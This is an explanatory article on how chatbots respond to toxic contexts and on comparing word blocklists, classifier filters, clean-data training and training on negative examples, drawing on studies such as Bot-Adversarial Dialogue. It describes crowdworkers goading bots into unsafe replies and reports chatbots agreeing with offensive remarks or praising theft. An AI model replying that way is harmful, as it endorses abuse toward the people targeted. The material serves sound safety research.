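# Training on negative examples versus blocklists and classifier filters: which handles toxic contexts never seen before?

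## The claim, and what counts as a context the model has never seen

Chatbots built on language models sometimes insult people, agree with hateful remarks or give dangerous advice, most often in response to a toxic context, which is a message or conversation so far that is abusive or invites an unsafe reply. To get a civil answer in such cases, developers can ban listed words, screen messages with a separate model, or change the chatbot's own training. One kind of training shows the chatbot examples of what it should not say, and its advocates hold that it copes better with abuse nobody anticipated. *Learn What NOT to Learn* (Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues, 2023), for instance, criticizes earlier methods for "limited generalization to unseen toxic input contexts" and proposes such training as the remedy.

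### How a chatbot comes to answer abuse with abuse

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(s_{x_t})}{\sum_{x' \in V} \exp(s_{x'})}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x_t$ a candidate for the next token, $s$ a score and $V$ the vocabulary. The software draws a token from this distribution, or searches for a likely sequence of tokens, then appends the result and repeats. Training computes the same distribution at each position in text that people wrote, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which raises the probability of the token the writer used. Standard training therefore treats all its data as positive examples, as Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022)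 point out in *The CRINGE Loss*, so the model is trained to imitate any insults in the data too.

Toxic statements on the internet very often draw toxic replies, so a likely continuation of an insult is another insult. A reply can also do harm by agreeing with an offensive comment. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with them in the Reddit conversations they studied, compared with 13% of replies to inoffensive comments. They guess that people who disagree mostly don't reply. Two models trained on web text, DialoGPT and GPT-3, were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) call this the yea-sayer effect in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*. Because "I agree with you!" is harmful only when it follows something like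 a hateful remark, a safeguard that reads only the reply has little to detect.

Those chatbots did little more than imitate conversation. Assistants now usually go through a further stage of training on human preferences. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) note in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* that models first encounter rejected or unsafe answers in this last stage. Negative examples are now routine, but it remains unclear how much they contribute and how far beyond the training data their effect extends.

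### Where each safeguard acts

Suppose a user types, "The new guy at work is an idiot. Everyone from his country is, right?", and the model's most likely reply is "Yeah, they all are."

A blocklist is a fixed list of banned words or phrases. If "idiot" is on the list, a blocklist applied to the input stops this message, but it also stops "I felt like an idiot, I left my keys in the car." A blocklist applied to the output lets the reply through, because every word of it is ordinary. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) describe a version that works during the search for a reply, so the model has to find a phrasing without the listed words. They warn that this phrasing could still be unsafe.

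A classifier filter is a separate model trained on labelled messages to tell safe from unsafe. It can read the user's message, the draft reply or both. In a two-stage system, a stock reply replaces any draft that the filter flags. Xu and colleagues wrote one that begins "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say"; their alternative changes the subject to a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087. A filter that reads only the draft will probably let through "Yeah, they all are" as a reply to a toxic message.

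Clean-only training acts earlier, on the data. Developers run a classifier over the training conversations and delete every exchange in which it flags the message or the reply as unsafe, including one like this. A stricter variant also deletes everything written by frequent offenders, whom Xu and colleagues defined as users with more than 12% of their posts flagged. Developers have to clean the huge first round of training data, because if they clean only the smaller sets that come later, the model keeps the offensive language it has already learned.

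Baked-in safety keeps the offensive message in the training data and replaces the reply. The remark about the colleague is now followed by an offer to talk about something else, and the model learns by plain imitation to reply that way. No filter runs once the chatbot is in use.

Contrastive training also keeps the bad reply, "Yeah, they all are," and labels it as a negative example, something the model should not produce after this message. Training lowers the probability of that reply, or of similar text, and raises the probability of safe replies.

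Baked-in safety and contrastive training are easy to confuse. Both expose the model to toxic contexts, but baked-in safety gives it only good replies to copy, while contrastive training also uses negative examples. If contrastive training beats clean-only training, the gain may come from the toxic contexts alone. If it beats baked-in safety when both train on the same contexts, that is much better evidence that the negative examples caused the gain.

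### The argument for contrastive training

Laid out in steps, the case runs as follows.

1. **A blocklist misses harm in ordinary words.** That a list matches only what is on it needs no experiment. How much harm slips past is an empirical matter, and the amount looks large. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) names stereotype, sarcasm, irony, humour and metaphor as ways to express hate without any telltale word. When Baheti and colleagues checked DialoGPT's offensive replies against a lexicon of 378 bad words and patterns, only 3.35% contained one. DialoGPT's makers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, which cleaned up the vocabulary and left much of the offence. Lists also err in the other direction, since, as *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) notes, people swear for emphasis and some groups have reclaimed the slurs once aimed at them.

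2. **A filter's boundary comes from its training data, and a filter can only block or replace.** The second half is a fact about the simplest design. Developers can also have a classifier pick the best of several drafts, which softens the complaint. The first half is true of anything that learns from data, chatbots included, so the empirical content lies in how badly filters do beyond their data. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, give some reason for worry: the five commercial moderation services they audited often leaned on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, let coded hate pass and flagged replies that argued against hate.

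3. **A model that learned from clean text alone has no example of how to respond to abuse.** If the cleaning worked, this holds by construction. That the model will then respond badly is an empirical prediction. Xu and colleagues expect it to repeat the user's offensive language, because their models often copy the input, and Dinan and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots from clean data "sometimes react with counter-aggression" to abuse.

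4. **A negative example adds information that positive examples lack.** This step is part mathematics and part empirical.

The mathematical part of the claim can be seen in the training rule. If we treat each whole reply as a single choice, and imitation has raised a safe reply's probability to 0.6 in some context, the loss is $-\log 0.6$, about 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 is on harmless alternatives or on an insult. Raising the safe reply's probability further lowers the total probability of all other replies, since probabilities sum to one, but the loss doesn't target the insult specifically, as it would if the insult were a negative example.

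Learning theory has a more general version, which goes back to E. Mark Gold's work in the 1960s. A learner who sees 4, 8 and 12 might guess the rule "even numbers" when the true rule is "multiples of four". No correct example can contradict that guess, because every multiple of four is even, but a single 6 labelled "wrong" would. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to false statements. It proves that a detector given only correct statements cannot determine, for most collections of possible truths, whether a model produces errors, while a detector given labelled correct and incorrect statements can do so for every countable collection.

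That theorem, however, assumes a learner that eventually receives a label for every possible statement, and no safety dataset comes close. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a more realistic case, in which the learner sees examples of a target language and of a harmful language that may overlap with it. The safe language is the target language with the harmful part removed. The paper proves that no algorithm can identify the safe language in general. The harmful examples are only a subset of all the negatives, because many strings belong to neither language and the learner never receives a label for them. Generating safe text without identifying the whole safe language is still at least as hard as Gold's original problem. These are worst-case results about adversarial sequences of examples, so they don't predict how an actual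 chatbot will behave. But they show that having some negative examples doesn't logically guarantee that a learner can find the boundary between safe and harmful text.

We therefore need to measure how much a limited set of negatives helps in practice. Hamdan and Yuret did this on multiple-choice questions, a very different task from handling toxicity. Training on right answers did little to make plausible wrong answers less likely, while training on wrong answers sharply separated the likelihoods of the two, and near-misses helped most. For a chatbot, a near-miss would be a reply like "Yeah, they all are", which is fluent and relevant but wrong.

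Even if all four steps hold, the conclusion also requires that what a model learns from negative examples carries over to contexts the examples didn't come from. This is the main claim, and only experiments can settle it. A model may learn a great deal about the contexts its examples came from and nothing about others.

### A classifier learns from negative examples too

The case for negative examples applies to filters as much as to chatbots. A safety classifier trains on safe and unsafe messages, which are positive and negative examples. The learner in the theorem by Karbasi and colleagues is a detector, so the result supports classifiers at least as directly as it supports contrastive training. Adolphs and colleagues list classifiers among the established ways of learning from negative examples, though this approach trains an additional model and leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged.

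The approaches differ in whether the chatbot itself or a separate filter does the learning, which matters in practice. A chatbot trained on negative examples can stay on the subject and disagree about the colleague, whereas a two-stage system drops the topic. Xu and colleagues add that anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filter off. But they also note that an improved filter can be combined with an existing chatbot without retraining it.

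None of this is evidence about which approach generalises better. A fair test would train the chatbot and the filter on the same labelled examples and test both on the same new contexts. If the chatbot trains on tens of thousands of labelled conversations and the filter on Wikipedia comments, the result reflects the datasets as much as the methods. The two approaches also overlap. In baked-in safety, a classifier decides which replies to replace, so the chatbot is trained to imitate any harmful replies the classifier misses.

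### How new is new?

Hardly any abuse is new to a large language model in the strict sense. The chatbot in the experiments by Xu and colleagues first trained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit, and it would be surprising if any common insult were missing. "Unseen" can only sensibly mean absent from the safety training. Within that meaning there is a wide range. Take a chatbot whose safety training consisted of English conversations in which paid crowdworkers baited a bot with insults:

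| Test on | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same source | The particular wording | Conversations held back from the same collection |
| A new dataset | The writers, the setting and the labelling rules | Abusive comments from a news site |
| A new kind of harm | What makes a reply unsafe | Requests for help with self-harm |
| A new language | The language | Similar insults in Hindi |
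| Real users | Possibly everything at once | Whatever people type into a public chatbot |

The top row is a same-source test. The others are held-out tests, which use a dataset, kind of harm, language or user population that the safety training lacked. For decades, researchers in language processing mostly split one dataset at random and tested on the part they had set aside. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews the many cases in which models that scored very well on such splits failed once the genre, topic or population changed, often because they had learned shortcuts peculiar to the dataset. When one of their own classifiers led on a test set, Xu and colleagues explained that it was the only one trained on data from that source. A same-source result is therefore fair evidence that a method works, but only weak evidence that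 it will handle abuse nobody anticipated.

The rows below it are only roughly in order of difficulty. For a model that handles many languages well, a familiar insult in Hindi may be easier than a new kind of harm in English. A model that has learned its training labels well can also score poorly on a new dataset because the new labellers drew the line elsewhere. Real users also differ from crowdworkers following instructions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, collected real queries to an open-source chatbot and found that they differed so much from the social media posts behind most toxicity datasets that models trained on those datasets did poorly.

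Every row also needs harmless messages alongside the toxic ones, to detect over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A chatbot that answers everything with "I don't know how to respond" is safe in any language, so without harmless messages a method can appear to generalise well when it has only made the model refuse more often.

### Circular judging

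The cheap way to score safety is to generate a few thousand replies and count how many a classifier flags. This works tolerably until the same classifier has also labelled the training data. Harmful replies divide into those the classifier catches and those it misses:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{harmful, flagged}) + P(\text{harmful, missed})$$

Training on the classifier's labels reduces the harmful replies that the classifier flags, and the score counts only those. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful replies in 1,000, and the classifier flags 80 of them with no false alarms. If training cuts the flagged replies to 8 but leaves the 20 missed ones unchanged, the reported rate falls tenfold, from 8% to 0.8%, while the true rate falls a bit less than fourfold, from 10% to 2.8%. The gap is likely to widen for unfamiliar kinds of harm, because a classifier misses more of them.

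Using a different classifier as the judge helps, but less if it learned from the same data and shares the same blind spots. The problem is clearest in two-stage systems, which use a classifier as a filter. Xu and colleagues observe that if the same classifier is both filter and judge, the system will appear perfect, and that if the two differ, much of the score reflects how similar they are. They advocate using only human judgment to evaluate these systems.

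Human ratings are noisy too. Five crowdworkers rated each conversation for Baheti and colleagues, and their agreement on what was offensive was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. For replies written by chatbots, it was 0.32. Pooling the ratings helped a good deal. On a sample of 40 conversations, the pooled labels for offensiveness matched a careful annotator's with an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

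## Word lists, classifiers and safety training compared on one chatbot in 2020

In October 2020, Xu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tested word lists, classifier filters, training on clean data only and baked-in safety on versions of one chatbot, and paid people to judge many of the replies. The chatbot, BlenderBot, had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and had been trained first on Reddit and then on four smaller collections of polite conversation. The scores are dated, since today's assistants are far larger and go through preference training that BlenderBot never had. But the team mostly kept the chatbot the same while changing the safeguard, so some of the comparisons are still relevant to which approach copes better with unfamiliar abuse.

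### Paying people to provoke a chatbot

Most of the labelled data available at the time consisted of single messages that people had written to other people. The team wanted conversations with a bot, so it asked crowdworkers to hold 14-turn conversations with one, talking naturally while trying to goad it into an unsafe reply. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and guessed how much of the population would object. Three other annotators then checked the labels. Their agreement on what was offensive was 0.53, where 1 would be unanimity. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are labelled offensive, and bots wrote a third of those.

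Workers often began by swearing at the bot. Existing classifiers catch that easily, so the team rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. The bots then gave more unsafe replies, even though the workers' own messages became less offensive. When one worker asked whether the bot had a least favourite country, BlenderBot replied that it lived in the US and hated it there. Overall, bots were still more likely to reply offensively to offensive messages, doing so about a third of the time, compared with 12.9% for safe messages.

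Workers also succeeded more often late in a conversation, which Xu and colleagues attribute to workers finding the particular bot's weak points. This affects how to read the main test, which uses 180 conversations kept out of the training data. Thirty came from attacks on each of six systems: the unprotected BlenderBot, two versions with a filter, two with baked-in safety, and one trained to use fewer gendered words. Every system wrote its own reply to the same conversation so far, and three people judged only that last reply, according to Xu and colleagues' project page.

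A fixed test like this gives every system the same provocations but doesn't adapt them to each one. The filter that scored best was not among the six systems that workers had probed for weak points, so a live attacker might have done better against it. The test was still convenient, and Dinan and colleagues reused its 180 conversations the following year to test other chatbots.

### How much a filter loses on an unfamiliar source

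The team trained its general-purpose classifier on three datasets, none of which contained conversations with a bot. The largest, Wikipedia Toxic Comments, has about 150,000 comments collected to identify personal attacks online. One of the others has 8,000 offensive messages gathered for chatbot safety, and the other has 16,000 examples that crowdworkers wrote to fool an earlier classifier.

The researchers scored classifiers by F1 on the unsafe class. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged messages that are truly unsafe, and recall, $R$, is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

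$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 100 here. A classifier has an F1 of 61 if it misses 39 of every 100 unsafe messages and 39 of every 100 messages it flags are safe.

The general classifier scored 85.0 on new Wikipedia comments and 61.0 on BAD. Making it more than twice as large did not help (60.7), and neither did adding Reddit and chat messages that an earlier classifier had labelled (61.5). Adding BAD's training conversations raised the score to 80.8. Scores on the older collections barely changed, so the classifier had not become much better at detecting abuse in general.

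The BAD conversations were distinctive because workers were trying to provoke the bot and because a message's meaning often depended on earlier ones. To separate these two factors, the team trained another version on BAD messages without their context. It scored 78.3, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the adversarial part matters most. That doesn't quite follow, because the context-free version also learned from the same pool of workers, talking to the same bots under the same labelling rules. Familiarity with the source would explain the jump equally well.

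On BAD's validation set, a classifier trained on four-message excerpts scored 80.6 when given four messages and 67.9 when given one.

The classifier covered other kinds of risk much less well. The team collected conversations about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and dating, where a clumsy bot can do harm without insulting anyone. The safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of those messages. Its training labels covered offensiveness and many of the messages were harmless, so the low rate isn't exactly a failure, but it does show that a filter for insults covers few other risks.

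### The same classifier as filter and as teacher

The team's two-stage system screened both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply, and changed the subject if the classifier flagged either. The new topic stayed in the conversation history so the chatbot could continue from it. When a worker described going to the park to steal people's belongings, BlenderBot without the filter said it sounded like a lot of fun, while the filtered version suggested talking about Cheetos.

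Baked-in safety applies the same rule to the training data: if the classifier flags the last message of a context $x$ or the human reply $y$, a change of subject, $y^{\text{safe}}$, replaces $y$. Training then minimizes, in effect,

$$L = -\sum_{\text{unflagged}} \log p(y \mid x) \; - \; w \sum_{\text{flagged}} \log p(y^{\text{safe}} \mid x)$$

where $w$ sets how heavily the flagged examples count. The original unsafe reply appears nowhere in this sum, so nothing penalises it directly, and the study contains no contrastive training.

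The team trained for safety both by fine-tuning the finished BlenderBot (training it further) and by training a new model from scratch. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), the peer-reviewed version of the study, added a test on 180 Wikipedia comments, which are mostly blunter than the BAD provocations. The team reasoned that a bot that merely repeats the user's words could handle subtle questions safely but would fail on profanity. The table gives the share of replies that human judges called safe.

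| System | F1 on BAD of the classifier used | Safe, 180 adversarial conversations | Safe, 180 Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected BlenderBot | none | 55.0% | 67.8% |
| Baked in, from scratch | not given | 68.3% | 100% |
| Baked in by fine-tuning, general classifier | about 61 | 75.6% | 99.4% |
| Baked in by fine-tuning, general classifier with extra Reddit and chat labels | about 61 | 78.3% | 100% |
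| Filter, older classifier from 2019 | 48.3 | 78.2% | 98.3% |
| Filter, general classifier with extra Reddit and chat labels | about 61 | 83.9% | 97.8% |
| Filter, general classifier | about 61 | 87.2% | 98.3% |
| Filter, classifier trained on BAD | 80.8 | 94.4% | 97.8% |

The best filter scored 94.4% and the best baked-in model scored 78.3%, but the comparison is unfair because the filter, unlike the baked-in models, had trained on tens of thousands of messages from the same source as the test. The team never used the BAD classifier's labels to bake in safety, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the method.

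A fair comparison uses the same classifier for both methods. With the general classifier, the filter gave 87.2% safe replies and baked-in training gave 75.6%, a difference of 21 replies in 180, which is more than chance would easily produce. With the extra Reddit and chat labels, the figures were 83.9% and 78.3%, a difference of ten replies, which chance could easily explain. Within each pair, both methods used the same chatbot, labels and change of subject, and neither had trained on BAD. So on a dataset new to both, the filter did at least as well as the training. This is evidence against the idea that training safety into a chatbot automatically makes it generalise better, though negative examples might have changed the result.

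The live attacks during data collection showed the same pattern. Annotators marked as offensive 9.9% of replies from the bot with the general filter, 19.3% from the matching baked-in model and 29.4% from the unprotected bot. The researchers warn against relying on these figures because the workers' skill changed over time. The warning seems justified, because the version with fewer gendered words had 40.1% of its replies marked offensive in the live attacks but almost exactly matched the unprotected bot on the fixed test.

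Although the filter's F1 was only 61, the chatbot using it was safe 87.2% of the time, partly because the unprotected bot was already safe 55% of the time. The filter also had two chances to catch each exchange, once on the message and once on the reply. False alarms didn't lower the score, because an unnecessary change of subject still counted as safe.

In friendly conversation, the general filter changed the subject in 2.6% of replies, the BAD filter in 0.3% and the baked-in models in at most 0.5%. When asked which bot they would rather talk to for a long time, people showed no significant preference between the unprotected bot and any of the protected ones. These results rule out constant evasion in ordinary chat, but friendly chat contains few harmless messages that resemble abuse, so the study did not really measure over-refusal.

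Adding a second classifier for the sensitive topics raised the general filter's score from 87.2% to 92.2% and the BAD filter's from 94.4% to 96.6%, but the chatbot then changed the subject in 8.0% and 4.8% of ordinary replies, respectively.

### What the baked-in models may have learned instead

On the Wikipedia comments, 99.4–100% of the baked-in models' replies were safe, compared with 97.8–98.3% for the filters, a gap of at most four replies in 180. If anything, the filters had an advantage here, since all their classifiers had trained on other comments from that dataset. It is unclear why the baked-in models did so well on this kind of abuse and so much worse on the other.

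The model with safety baked in from scratch had probably learned, at least in part, to change the subject whenever a message looked like Reddit. In automatic scoring, it changed the subject in 97.2% of 2,000 contexts from Reddit, but in only 0.4% of 2,000 contexts from friendly crowdworker chat. The Reddit conversations weren't rude enough to explain this difference, since the scoring classifier flagged only 16.5% of the human replies in them. Reacting to the style of a message would help explain why the model got a perfect score on Wikipedia comments, which also look like internet comments, but only 68.3% on the BAD conversations, which look much more like crowdworker chat.

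The researchers don't offer this explanation, and confirming it would require a test with harmless Reddit messages, but it fits their results across the settings they tried. As they raised $w$ from 0.1 to 1.5 for one fine-tuned model, changes of subject on Reddit rose from 0.2% to 66.1% of replies and flagged replies fell from 7.5% to 0.9%, while its behaviour in friendly chat hardly changed. The from-scratch model was the safest by the automatic score, with 0.1% of its Reddit replies flagged, but human judges of the adversarial test ranked it below both fine-tuned models.

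### Banned words

The team took two existing lists of offensive terms and blocked every listed term while BlenderBot generated replies. Before blocking, the scoring classifier flagged 10.0% of replies to Reddit messages. One list reduced this to 9.1% and the other to 7.9%. In friendly chat, the rate stayed at 1.8% with one list and fell to 1.7% with the other.

Word lists helped little because only 1.7% of the unprotected bot's Reddit replies contained a word on the scoring list, so most of the flagged replies had nothing for such a list to block. When a list did block something, the chatbot could often still produce an unsafe reply in permitted words. Xu and colleagues then dropped the approach, so human judges never scored it and it was not tested in the 180 adversarial conversations. The evidence on word lists is therefore weaker than the evidence comparing filters with baked-in safety,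 but an improvement of one or two percentage points by an automatic count gives little reason to expect a large improvement in human judges' scores.

A word list can work well when the unwanted material has its own vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a list of 6,178 technical terms for removing texts relevant to biological weapons from training data. The list matched 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Insults are harder to catch this way, because someone can insult a colleague's country using only common words, while researchers can hardly write about a pathogen without naming it.

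### Clean training data

Training a chatbot from scratch is expensive, so Xu and colleagues used smaller models, with 400 million parameters, to test training only on cleaned data. Deleting every flagged exchange left 70% of the Reddit data, and deleting everything written by frequent offenders left 30%. When the model was trained on uncleaned data, the scoring classifier flagged 15.9% of its replies to Reddit messages. This fell to 5.8% with flagged exchanges deleted, but only to 11.1% with frequent offenders' messages deleted, despite the much larger loss of data, because many otherwise civil users occasionally write something toxic.

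After fine-tuning on polite conversation, the model trained without flagged exchanges was at 6.8%. A baked-in model of the same size rose from 0.05% to 13.2% after fine-tuning on polite conversation alone, losing most of the effect of its earlier training. Mixing enough changes of subject back into the fine-tuning data lowered its rate to 0.2%, and its replies overlapped with human ones about as much as before.

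A classifier from 2019 flagged 0.2% of responses from the model trained on toxic contexts, against 6.8% from the other model. The comparison is fair in that both models relied on a safety classifier to clean or relabel their data, but the gap is hard to trust because of the older classifier used to measure it. That classifier probably shared training data with the one that supplied the labels, and it would not normally flag a change of subject, however often the model changes the subject to avoid responding.

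The team's main argument against clean-only training was that such a model may copy the user's abuse. They did not test this directly, because the small clean-only models never faced the adversarial conversations. Human judges provided some indirect evidence. Fine-tuning the 2.7-billion-parameter model on polite conversation cut the flagged share of its Reddit replies from 19.3% to 10.0%, but did not improve its results on the adversarial test, where 57.2% of its replies were safe before the fine-tuning and 55.0% after. This model was not strictly clean-only, though, because its first round of training was full of Reddit abuse.

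### Newer tests of clean-only training

Developers still filter their training data. For *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, they removed the 5% of documents in each language that a classifier scored as most toxic. The benefit can be modest. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing about the most toxic 9% of a large text collection lowered a model's toxicity score after toxic prompts from 88.9 to 83.3, but also made the model slightly worse at recognising toxicity.

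Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, compared list-based cleaning, classifier-based cleaning and a penalty on toxic text. They trained the same models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. For the two cleaning methods, they replaced the text they removed with clean text to keep the amount equal. For the penalty, they left the toxic text in, estimated how much each training token raised the probability of toxic output, and trained the model to make the worst 2% of tokens less likely.

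The prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The models wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation from a model with a billion parameters.

| Training data | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | All prompts | All prompts, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
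| Everything | 84.8% | 33.5% | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Texts with banned words removed | 63.7% | 26.0% | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| Texts flagged by a classifier removed | 51.3% | 20.1% | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| Toxic tokens penalised | 10.1% | 2.9% | 6.5% | 23.0% |

Classifier-based cleaning beat the word list, but half of the toxic prompts still led to toxic output. The cleaning cut the rate of toxic output by about 40% on toxic and non-toxic prompts alike. If models trained only on clean text were especially bad at handling abuse, the cut should have been smaller on toxic prompts. The result doesn't support the copying argument, but it doesn't refute it either, because these models continue sentences and don't hold conversations.

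The penalty reduced toxic output far more than either form of cleaning, as advocates of negative examples would predict, but the size of the reduction depends on which classifier measures it. The first three columns of figures use the same classifier that picked the toxic examples for the penalty, and on that measure toxic output fell ninefold. On a different classifier, built to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotypes, it fell 2.4-fold. The penalty still beat both forms of cleaning there, but the smaller reduction is about what one would expect from a method that has learned to avoid what one particular classifier flags as toxic. The penalty's examples also came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles contexts from other sources. The penalised model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and its perplexity, a measure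 of prediction error, rose from 18.7 to 22.2.

Cleaning also leaves gaps when developers fine-tune a chatbot on conversations that may contain abuse. *Optimus* (2025) reports that removing flagged samples still left the chatbot toxic because the classifier had missed some toxic ones. Adding new "healing" conversations to the data worked significantly better than removal alone. In a related approach, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite toxic passages in pretraining data while keeping their meaning.

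Missed examples are probably only part of the explanation. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators that differed only in how many unsafe pictures their data contained. When 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 20.6% of the images generated on a test of mostly adversarial prompts were unsafe. The figure was still 16.6% with every flagged picture removed, and 13.6% when the team discarded anything that any of four classifiers flagged. Benign prompts produced about 1% unsafe images regardless of the training data. The researchers suspect that the generator can assemble unsafe scenes from harmless parts. Images are a different medium, but a language model can presumably build insults from ordinary words in much the same way.

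Clean data may even make later safety training less effective. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter language models on clean web text, with or without posts from the abusive forum 4chan. Before safety training, the model with 10% 4chan data averaged 46.1 out of 100 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, as scored by a standard classifier, against 31.2 for the clean model. The team then trained both with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of contrastive training that raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The scores fell to 13.0 for the 4chan model and 29.7 for the clean one. Training on good answers alone reversed the gap only slightly, to 25.8 against 28.0.

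The researchers think this happens because a model needs a clear internal representation of toxicity before training can suppress it. They found that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations detected toxic text more accurately when the model had trained on 4chan. The benefit faded when 4chan made up more than about 15% of the data. The evidence is narrow, covering one model size and one toxic forum. If the result holds more widely, developers who delete abusive text from the first round of training make negative examples less useful in the last round.

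## Penalising unsafe words one at a time: unlikelihood training, DIRECTOR and CRINGE

None of the safeguards in the 2020 comparison used unsafe replies as examples of what to avoid. By the end of 2022, researchers at the same company had tried three methods that did, on chatbots from the BlenderBot family: unlikelihood training, DIRECTOR and CRINGE. Developers have since mostly moved to other methods, and the chatbot in the toxicity tests had only 400 million parameters, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But the methods are simple enough to show what a negative example does inside a model, and the researchers compared them with a classifier trained on the same labels.

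### Unlikelihood training

Standard training only raises the probability of the text it sees. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a term that lowers it. They wanted to stop models repeating themselves. When their model always chose the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For each token $c$ that the model should avoid at some point in the text, they added this penalty to the usual loss, multiplied by an adjustable weight:

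$$-\log\left(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives the unwanted token a probability of 0.6, the penalty is $-\log 0.4$, or about 0.92. At a probability of 0.1, the penalty is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11. Training therefore acts mostly on the unwanted tokens that the model is likely to produce.

Welleck and colleagues picked the unwanted tokens automatically, by looking for words that had already appeared. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) penalised every token in replies that contradicted something in the conversation. The same method works for toxic replies. If "Yeah, they all are" is a negative example after the remark about the new colleague, training lowers the probability of "Yeah" after that remark, then of "they" after the remark and "Yeah", and so on to the end. Most of these words are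 harmless on their own, but the method can't identify which one made the reply toxic.

The penalty also doesn't specify what the chatbot should say instead. The calculus shows where the lost probability goes. If we treat the scores $s$ as free to move separately, one training step of size $\eta$ on the penalty alone changes them by

$$\Delta s_c = -\eta\, p_c, \qquad \Delta s_i = \eta\, \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\, p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

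Every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability it already has. Suppose the model's first word is "Yeah" with probability 0.6, "Yes" with 0.3 and "Sorry" with 0.1, and we penalise "Yeah". A step of size 1 moves the three probabilities to about 0.36, 0.51 and 0.13. Nearly all the gain goes to "Yes", which also agrees with the insult.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this tendency the squeezing effect and analyses it for a harsher penalty that lowers $\log p_c$ directly. Most of the probability moves to whichever output the model already favoured, and the effect is worse when the penalised output was already unlikely. Unlikelihood training is gentler in that case because it multiplies the harsher penalty's push by $p_c/(1-p_c)$, which is 1.5 when the bad token has probability 0.6 but only 0.11 when it has probability 0.1.

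Training on good replies at the same time shows the model which tokens to make more likely. This helps most when a good token and a bad one compete at the same position, the case Welleck and colleagues analysed. If the likelihood and unlikelihood terms have equal weight there, the scores of all tokens other than those two rise only when the bad token's probability is above 0.5. But a labelled toxic reply usually has no corrected version, so there is no good token at that position.

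### DIRECTOR: a classifier inside the chatbot

A language model ends in an output layer, or head, that turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, added a second head beside it. For every candidate token, the second head estimates the probability that the text is acceptable if that token comes next. Ordinary conversation trains the first head, messages labelled safe or unsafe train the second, and both kinds of data adjust the body of the model that the heads share. To choose each word, the software multiplies the two outputs:

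$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\, P_{\text{safe}}(x_t)^{\gamma}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\gamma$ sets how much the safety estimate counts. If the first head gives "Yeah" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, and the second gives them safety scores of 0.3 and 0.9, then with $\gamma = 1$ the probability of "Yeah" falls to about 0.33. With $\gamma = 5$, the value Arora and colleagues chose for their toxicity tests, it falls to about 0.006.

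An earlier system called FUDGE also steered a chatbot word by word, but it ran a separate classifier over the ten most likely tokens at each step, which made replies almost nine times slower. DIRECTOR scores the whole vocabulary at once and slowed the chatbot by roughly 25% to 40%.

This makes DIRECTOR hard to classify as either training or filtering. The second head is a classifier that runs whenever the chatbot is in use, much like a filter, but it also depends on changes to the chatbot itself. When the researchers froze the original chatbot and trained only the second head, the share of safe replies to toxic prompts dropped from 90.3% to 77.5%.

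Most of the labelled training messages were single comments with no reply, so Arora and colleagues used each comment as both the message and the reply. A typical negative example therefore trained the model not to answer an insult by repeating it. This addressed a common failure, since the unprotected chatbot often repeated the user's offensive words. Such examples seem to be much less direct training against politely agreeing with a bigot.

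### CRINGE: choosing what to say instead

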